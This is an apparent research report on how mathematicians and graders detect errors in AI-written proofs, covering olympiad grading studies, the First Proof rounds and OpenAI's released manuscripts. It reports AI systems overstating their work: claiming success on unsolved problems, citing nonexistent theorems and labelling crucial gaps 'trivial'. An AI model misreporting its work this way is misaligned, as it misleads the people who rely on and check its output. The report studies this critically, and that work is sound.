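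Only about a fifth of the solutions had no wrong step. The rate varied widely between models, and Claude Sonnet 4 produced 4 fully correct solutions out of 72. Annotators therefore had good reason to expect errors, which should have kept them alert. If current models make far fewer errors on problems like these, annotators might need more time to catch the same share of them because of the low-prevalence effect.

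### Grading whole proofs

Competition graders judge the proof as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 7. In *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), four judges graded 11 models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Each judge had been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the last stage of selection for one. They practised on problems from the previous year, and two of them graded each solution independently. The competition publishes no official marking scheme, so the judges checked solutions from a mathematics forum, and the researchers used these to write one.

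No model averaged more than 30% of the available points. Yet the models' answers almost always included a claim to have solved the problem. The only notable exceptions were two answers from o3 that included an admission that it couldn't give a rigorous solution. According to Petrov and colleagues, human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. A grader can often use a person's doubts to find the weak part of an argument, but the judges found almost no expressions of doubt in these proofs to guide them.

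Clear writing didn't indicate correctness either. The judges found the solutions by o3-mini and o1-pro generally clear and logically arranged, but the two models averaged 0.9 and 1.2 points out of 42. Gemini 2.5 Pro presented its work much less clearly and averaged 10.3. The judges also noticed that o3-mini often called an essential step "trivial" instead of proving it, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro cited theorems and papers that didn't seem to exist. All four of its attempts at the last problem included references that the judges couldn't find.

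These judges were experienced, had a marking scheme, and knew that most of the solutions were poor. They could give low marks to a well-written proof when a student using the same model for homework might not. The study shows that well-written but wrong proofs are common and that prepared experts can reject many of them, but it does not measure how many errors those experts missed.

Dekoninck and colleagues had 13 judges with similar backgrounds check more than 5,000 proofs in four weeks. The judges marked each proof correct or incorrect and wrote a short justification. They could mark a verdict as uncertain, or decline to judge a proof that was too complex or convoluted. The researchers designed the process for speed because they didn't think judges could reasonably spend hours on every problem.

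Two judges graded about 10% of the proofs and agreed on 90.4% of them. Judges marked 43% of the proofs correct overall, so chance agreement would be about 51% and kappa about 0.80. This is much stronger evidence of agreement than the 87% in Uesato and colleagues' evaluation, although the raw percentage is only slightly higher.

Dekoninck and colleagues estimate that each judge was wrong about 5% of the time. If p is the chance that a judge gives the wrong verdict, and judges make mistakes independently, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong:

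0.904 = (1 − p)² + p²

This gives a p of about 0.05. The formula assumes that judges are as likely to reject a correct proof as to accept a flawed one, but the researchers' account of the disputes suggests otherwise. A coordinator reviewed the disagreements and found that most arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Better instructions could settle disputes about how much a proof may leave out, but they couldn't fix these oversights.

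If judges' only mistake was to accept flawed proofs, the same agreement rate would mean that each judge accepted about 8% of the flawed proofs. About 12% of the proofs a judge accepted would then be flawed, compared with about 7% if wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common.

Both estimates are too low if judges tend to miss the same errors, because a flaw that neither judge notices counts as agreement. The judges probably did miss some of the same errors. After several hundred proofs, the researchers began showing them an AI-written summary that listed possible problems with each proof but gave no verdict. Judges said the summaries made them faster and more accurate, but two judges who read the same summary may both miss a problem it leaves out.

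To test whether o4-mini's summaries biased the human judges, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the model's own. Agreement didn't change significantly after the summaries appeared. This makes it less likely that the judges simply copied the model, but the summaries may still have directed their attention towards some errors and away from others.

Research mathematicians who disagreed about short human-written proofs, by contrast, had often seen the same gap but differed on whether it mattered. Dekoninck and colleagues reduced that kind of dispute by specifying which omissions and minor mistakes were acceptable, and by revising the instructions after a trial in which two judges graded about a third of 300 proofs. The remaining disputes arose mostly because judges failed to notice errors.

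### Agreement on marks

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked two experts to grade 48 solutions to the same USA Olympiad problems from 0 to 7. The researchers made these solutions by planting errors in correct ones, so they differ from ordinary AI-written proofs. Each error was meant to lower the grade by a certain number of points under the marking scheme.

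The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the solutions. Their marks were within one point for 85% and within two points for 94%, and differed by three points or more for about three solutions. The reported weighted kappa was 0.76. This version of kappa weights disagreements by the square of the difference, so a gap of three points counts nine times as much as a gap of one.

The 58% exact-match rate isn't directly comparable with the 90.4% in the Open Proof Corpus, because these graders chose among eight marks instead of two verdicts. Two experts can find the same error and disagree about whether to deduct one point or two. They can also give the same mark for different reasons, if each finds an error that the other misses. Researchers therefore can't tell from the marks alone how many of the planted errors each expert found. They would have to compare the experts' written reasons with the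 list of planted errors.

Ospanov and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 produce flawed proofs in a similar way, and two experts graded 50 of them. The experts gave identical marks 51% of the time and never differed by more than one point. They agreed at least as closely as on the human-made errors, though the samples are small and the model worked from the same kind of marking scheme that defines how many points to deduct for each error.

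## Reports from mathematicians and physicists checking AI research

Unlike most labellers and competition graders, someone who checks an AI's proof of an unsolved research problem has no known solution to compare it with, and few others may know the subject well enough to help. In 2026, mathematicians did much of this checking in public. Their reports show how people find errors in real research, but not how many errors experts miss, because the reports include only errors that someone has found.

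### Ten unpublished problems

The first organised test began in February, when Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, a paper containing ten questions from their own research. They had already proved the answers, each in five pages or fewer, but kept the proofs encrypted for a week so that anyone could try the problems with AI. On 13 February they posted their solutions, with comments.

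OpenAI posted an unreleased model's attempts at all ten problems just after midnight, California time, on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) listed five of them as likely to be correct, based on feedback from experts. OpenAI had at first thought its proof for problem 2 was probably correct too, but now believed it was wrong. It credited the organisers' commentary and further community analysis for this change of view, but did not say who found the flaw. OpenAI's own researchers had missed the error, which came to light within six days of publication. Outside readers had an advantage, because the organisers' solution to the same problem had been public since 13 February.

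The way OpenAI chose its proofs may have made the remaining errors harder to see. For some problems, people picked the best of a few attempts. Picking the most convincing attempt tends to eliminate those with visible errors but not those with errors the reader can't see. OpenAI also asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs after experts commented, which should have made those proofs easier to check.

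Almost as soon as the organisers revealed the answers, experts began to question several other solutions that had looked credible, according to Scientific American. A later Scientific American article, *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, credits OpenAI's model with five apparently correct proofs and Google DeepMind's Aletheia system with six, although experts disagreed about one of Aletheia's.

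In May, Castelvecchi (2026) reported in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that it was still unclear whether some of the submitted solutions were correct. The flaw in the solution to problem 2 lasted six days. It may have been found that quickly because OpenAI had publicly claimed success and many experts were looking, so this case is weak evidence of how long a typical error would last.

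### Errors that a person would not make

Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, told Scientific American that the first round had shown how hard it can be to check such proofs. He said some errors would almost make one want to object that "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" When a human author uses advanced terms correctly, a reader can usually assume the author also understands the basics. A reader who assumes the same of an AI-written proof may skip the lines that need checking.

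Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto who was not an organiser, said that students make errors without trying to, whereas the models "are not very honest". The article describes two typical faults in proofs: citing a published result as though it were stronger than it is, and making a crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation.

A proof can mislead in these ways without any intent to mislead. The experiments with reading and programming tasks suggest that training that rewards a reader's approval can favour text whose gaps are hard to see, but nothing in First Proof shows that this was the cause. Abouzaid and Litt were giving impressions from an informal exercise, and neither had systematically compared AI errors with human ones. The second round provides firmer evidence about where the errors are.

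### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

For the second round, described in *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the AI systems themselves. They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own and three harnesses, which are programs that call publicly available models many times to write and check a proof. The harnesses were ProofCouncil, from a team based mainly at ETH Zürich; Momus, from Princeton; and one from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). The four systems produced 39 solutions, each up to 12 pages long, to ten new problems.

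The organisers recruited 30 expert referees, three for each problem, and replaced the systems' names with animal names. Two or three referees read each solution, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard in June. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts. The editors then combined the verdicts into one decision.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
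|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (9 solutions) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 5 | 12 | 3 | 19 |

Research mathematicians often disagree about how much a proof may leave out, so the organisers gave referees a practical test for gaps and errors. Referees were to ask for minor revisions if they trusted any knowledgeable mathematician to fix the problem and saw no need to review the correction, and for major revisions otherwise. A correct and comprehensible proof could not rank below "minor revisions", however badly written.

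This test did not remove every dispute. On a problem about matroids, which are abstract models of linear independence, the referees debated whether ProofCouncil's solution needed major revisions or deserved rejection. The solution relies on a supposedly known fact and cites two sources for it, but one proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time working out how one might prove it. They agreed about what was missing but disagreed about how much it mattered.

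If all 30 referees worked for both days of the meeting, they spent about one and a half expert-days checking each solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for 117 dollars, about 12 dollars each, and even the most expensive harness cost less than 500 dollars per solution.

More than half of the solutions failed, so the referees had good reason to expect errors, and the tendency to miss rare targets should have had little effect. They also knew that the problems had answers, and in their reports they compared several of the AI's arguments with the human ones. Even with these favourable conditions, we can't work out from the round what share of the errors the referees caught. "Essentially flawless" means that two or three experts found nothing seriously wrong. The organisers could have measured the share caught by including some proofs with planted errors.

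### Where the errors were

A recurring complaint in the reports was that the solutions covered routine parts in detail but rushed through the hardest steps. The referees rejected ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to the matroid problem. It was generally clear and covered the easy material at length, but for the crucial step it gave a vague paragraph, an appeal to standard arguments and citations to important but irrelevant works.

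Human mathematicians, by contrast, tend to leave out what a reader can easily supply and spend their space on the difficult part. A reader used to this may think a step justified "by standard arguments" is safe to skip, but in these solutions the phrase sometimes appeared where the proof was missing.

This also affects the simple model of how missed errors add up, which assumes every step is equally likely to be wrong. If errors concentrate in the hardest steps, a reader who divides their attention evenly will spend most of it on lines that are probably correct. Readers with limited time would do better to start with the one or two steps on which the result depends, but they need enough expertise to identify them.

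The referees also found a wrong, irrelevant or invented citation in 13 of the 39 solutions. Ten of those 13 needed major revisions or were rejected, compared with 12 of the other 26. These numbers are small, and referees who had decided that a proof was bad may have checked its references more closely. Still, looking up a cited theorem is one of the few checks a reader can make without following the whole argument.

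At least five of the 19 rejected solutions included an admission that they were incomplete, whereas the AI systems in the earlier study of the USA Mathematical Olympiad almost always claimed success. None of the five came from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro on its own. Its prompt, which OpenAI supplied, told it not to return until it had a complete proof, which may have discouraged such admissions. The harnesses also had their own checking stages, and three of the five admissions came from Momus, whose software inserted disclaimers into some outputs after a technical fault. Whether a solution includes an admission can therefore depend as much on the software around a model as on the model itself.

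### What gave the errors away

The referees' reports often explain how a solution failed. The table gives six examples from the second round.

| Problem | Fault in the AI's solution | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Stretching of four-dimensional boxes | Two false inequalities on the first page | The two sides grow at different rates when the boxes are enlarged |
| The same problem | Quotes a theorem that settles the question | The cited paper contains no such theorem |
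| Weighted sums of coin tosses | Relies on a false comparison lemma | An explicit counterexample |
| A heat equation with random noise | Claims a result for every starting point | The known result covers only almost every one |
| Operator algebras | Invents a definition of the central concept | The cited paper is older than the general definition |
| Computability theory | Argues that no suitable structure exists | The problem's authors had found one |

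The first check is the same as a physicist's check of units. If every length doubles, both sides of a valid formula of this kind should grow by the same factor. In the AI's inequalities, one side grew as the fourth power of length and the other as the fifth. Anyone who thinks to try this check can reject the inequalities without reading the proof.

The second fault was just as easy for the right reader to find. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution wrongly attributes a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The theorem is essentially what the solution had to prove, so the rest follows immediately. All three referees noticed the error, but a reader who trusted the citation would have found no wrong step, because every later line is valid.

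The error in the heat equation problem is subtler. The problem asks whether a certain random process can settle into more than one long-run pattern of behaviour. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution cites a theorem as though it held for every starting point, but it holds only for almost every starting point, meaning that there can be exceptions as long as they have probability zero. Many arguments still work with such exceptions, but this proof needed the theorem to hold for every point, a requirement identified in the solution as the key point. The referees commented that a non-expert would have trouble isolating the error. The reader had to remember or look up exactly what the theorem says, since a units check or a few numerical examples would not have revealed the mistake.

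Physicists can often test a result separately from its derivation. In February, OpenAI described a collaboration in which GPT-5.2 proposed a formula for a gluon amplitude, which physicists use to calculate the probability that gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, will scatter in a particular way. An internal model then proved the formula, and the physicists verified it. Checking a formula against known limits and direct calculations in simple cases can show that it is wrong, but can't reveal errors in the derivation of a correct formula. OpenAI also chose to report this success, so it doesn't show how often physicists approve wrong AI calculations.

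### A sign error in three manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. About 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the collection as raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

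OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems the day after releasing them, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript, and the other two relied on that manuscript's construction, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts on unsolved math problems* explains. The two dependent manuscripts resemble the later steps of a derivation after its first error. A reader could have checked every line of their own arguments and found nothing wrong, because the error was in the manuscript they relied on.

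OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. The changes included repairs to proofs, corrected statements, clearer hypotheses and an update to an obsolete citation.

Reports conflict over who found the sign error. OpenAI says it discovered the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. But Infobae, citing Scientific American, says the company withdrew the manuscripts after experts detected a significant error. OpenAI should know how it learned of the error, but it has an interest in crediting its own audit. Neither report names the person who found the error or describes how they found it. For the 14 revised manuscripts, the only account of how the problems were found is OpenAI's general reference to its audit.

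Software later helped find more errors. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) describes OSVerify, a tool in which one AI agent suggests possible errors in a proof and another tests each suggestion. Its developers report that it found a nontrivial mistake in each of 11 OpenAI preprints, and that human experts confirmed the mistakes. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), Shurui Liu, a mathematician at Stanford, writes that the preprints came from the October release and that their main conclusions survived revision. Liu counts OSVerify among "our systems", so both accounts come from people with an interest in the tool.

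Perhaps nobody had read those pages closely, so the case doesn't show that experts had missed all 11 mistakes. It does support the idea that people can confirm an error more easily than they can find it. The number of the tool's objections that the experts rejected would be more informative, because every false objection also takes them time to check.

### Why the known errors give no error rate

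OpenAI withdrew or revised 17 of the 722 manuscripts in the first day, or 2.4%. OSVerify's developers found mistakes in 11 out of 11, or 100%. Neither figure is the error rate of the collection. The number of known errors depends on how much people have read and how well they read it, as well as on how many errors there are. Leaving false alarms aside,

share with a known error = share checked × share of these that are flawed × hit rate.

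If checkers had examined every manuscript and caught 80% of the flawed ones, then 2.4% with known errors would mean that about 3% were flawed. If they had examined only 5% of the manuscripts and caught half of the flawed ones among them, the same figure would mean that more than 90% of those they examined were flawed. We can't choose between these possibilities without knowing how many manuscripts people have checked.

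The 17 are also not comparable with one another, since three share a single error and some of the 14 revisions may only have made a sound proof clearer. Mathematicians also do not choose at random what to read. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told New Scientist that only seven of the 30 number theory manuscripts he looked at seemed relevant to him. Only one of them had a formal proof. Famous problems probably attract the most scrutiny, so errors in obscure manuscripts may go unnoticed for years.

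If OpenAI published the most impressive results from 4,000 attempts, false proofs of important theorems may have had a better chance of inclusion than true proofs of minor ones. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wants the company to publish the problems its model failed to solve as well. Infobae reports that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell University told Retraction Watch that he suspects people will find more errors. Both had seen the release, but their views are informed guesses rather than measurements.

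Referees could get a better estimate by reading a random sample. At the pace of the second First Proof round, reading 40 manuscripts of similar length would take about 60 expert-days and give an estimate with a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The estimate would include only the errors that the referees found.

A machine-checked proof doesn't remove the need to read the written one. In September, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and released it with a Lean version. A month later, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, reported that the two versions differ. One estimate in the written paper uses four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate uses five and so proves a weaker statement. The bound on the pressure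 also differs, and the Lean version reaches it by another argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, only that the Lean check doesn't show that its steps are right. To illustrate this, they gave a chatbot a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The false proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong, as putting x = 0 shows. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², so the computer accepted the theorem even though the error remained in the written proof.

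### Proofs that experts could not follow

Some readers could not understand the work well enough to look for errors. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote in The Conversation about a senior colleague who found a manuscript on a problem he had long considered especially interesting. He could not understand the manuscript. According to 24tv.ua's *OpenAI опубликовала 722 математические работы, но ученые уже обнаружили в них ошибки* (2026), he said he would have rejected it immediately if a journal had sent it to him to review.

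He was judging the writing and had not found a false step. A journal can return an unreadable paper and ask the author to rewrite it, but this manuscript was already public as a claimed solution. Lee asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the prominent results and got the reply that it was a serious hallucination that nobody should cite without a full expert audit. That is weak evidence of an error because, as Castelvecchi points out, language models still miss many errors in proofs and report some that don't exist.

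Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University described some of the texts as AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the papers he looked at cited other people's work better, Infobae reports. According to Infobae, the collection's size was an obstacle for Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut, who found it overwhelming just to go through the abstracts in a guide of about 40 pages.

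Liu describes a similar problem with Danus, a system he helped develop in which many AI agents build up a stock of proved facts. Experts found its papers hard to read quickly because they compressed too many steps and used unconventional notation. In one run, the agents proved 3,157 facts, of which the main theorem needed only 499, with chains up to 54 facts deep. A person checking the theorem would still have to check hundreds of linked results, any of which might contain an error.

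Correct proofs can also be hard to read. In the second First Proof round, the UCLA harness solved a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points. All three referees judged the proof complete and accepted it, but one warned that it was quite difficult to check line by line because its technical arguments were so interleaved and unmotivated. Abouzaid and colleagues also had a lucid proof that lacked its crucial step.

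### How long checking takes

Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician and First Proof organiser, told Castelvecchi that AI proofs can look convincing and that finding out whether they contain a mistake takes a lot of time. Rewriting them can also be slow. The mathematicians Alec Shelley and Henry Bosch used an AI system to connect two problems in geometry and mechanics, and Liu reports that it drafted a manuscript within an hour. After further improvements to the results, they spent several days with another model making the proof simpler and clearer before posting it.

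Important results attract more readers. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in the plane. Nine mathematicians verified the argument and wrote an explanation of it. Most AI proofs won't receive that much attention, particularly when hundreds appear on one day.

The proofs are also getting longer. In May, Castelvecchi reported that models could produce proofs of three or four pages at most. In August, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic posted a 108-page manuscript, produced by an internal version of Claude under his direction. It proposes an answer to a 1947 question about whether the six-dimensional sphere can carry a complex structure, which would let mathematicians describe the sphere locally with complex numbers. Another mathematician wrote his own exposition, and a third formalised the proof in Lean.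 By November, according to Liu, experts considered the construction plausible but were still checking it.

Checkers spend some of their time on objections that turn out to be wrong. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) reviewed 18 assessments of ten results that OpenAI announced in August. One assessment reported an apparent error in a formula for the probability that an event fails. The original had a bar over a symbol to indicate failure, but software lost the bar when extracting the text from a PDF. Without the bar, the formula referred to success and was false, so the reviewers could have supported their objection with a counterexample. They withdrew the objection after looking at the typeset page.

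Sienicki and Sienicki found no confirmed serious error in any of the ten main results. This is weak evidence that the results are right, because the two were assessing their own review project and many of the reports covered only parts of a proof. Two reviewers of one chapter also disagreed. One asked for minor revisions, while the other asked for major ones because several analytic steps were too compressed to check, but had no counterexample. Sienicki and Sienicki list that proof as neither wrong nor verified.
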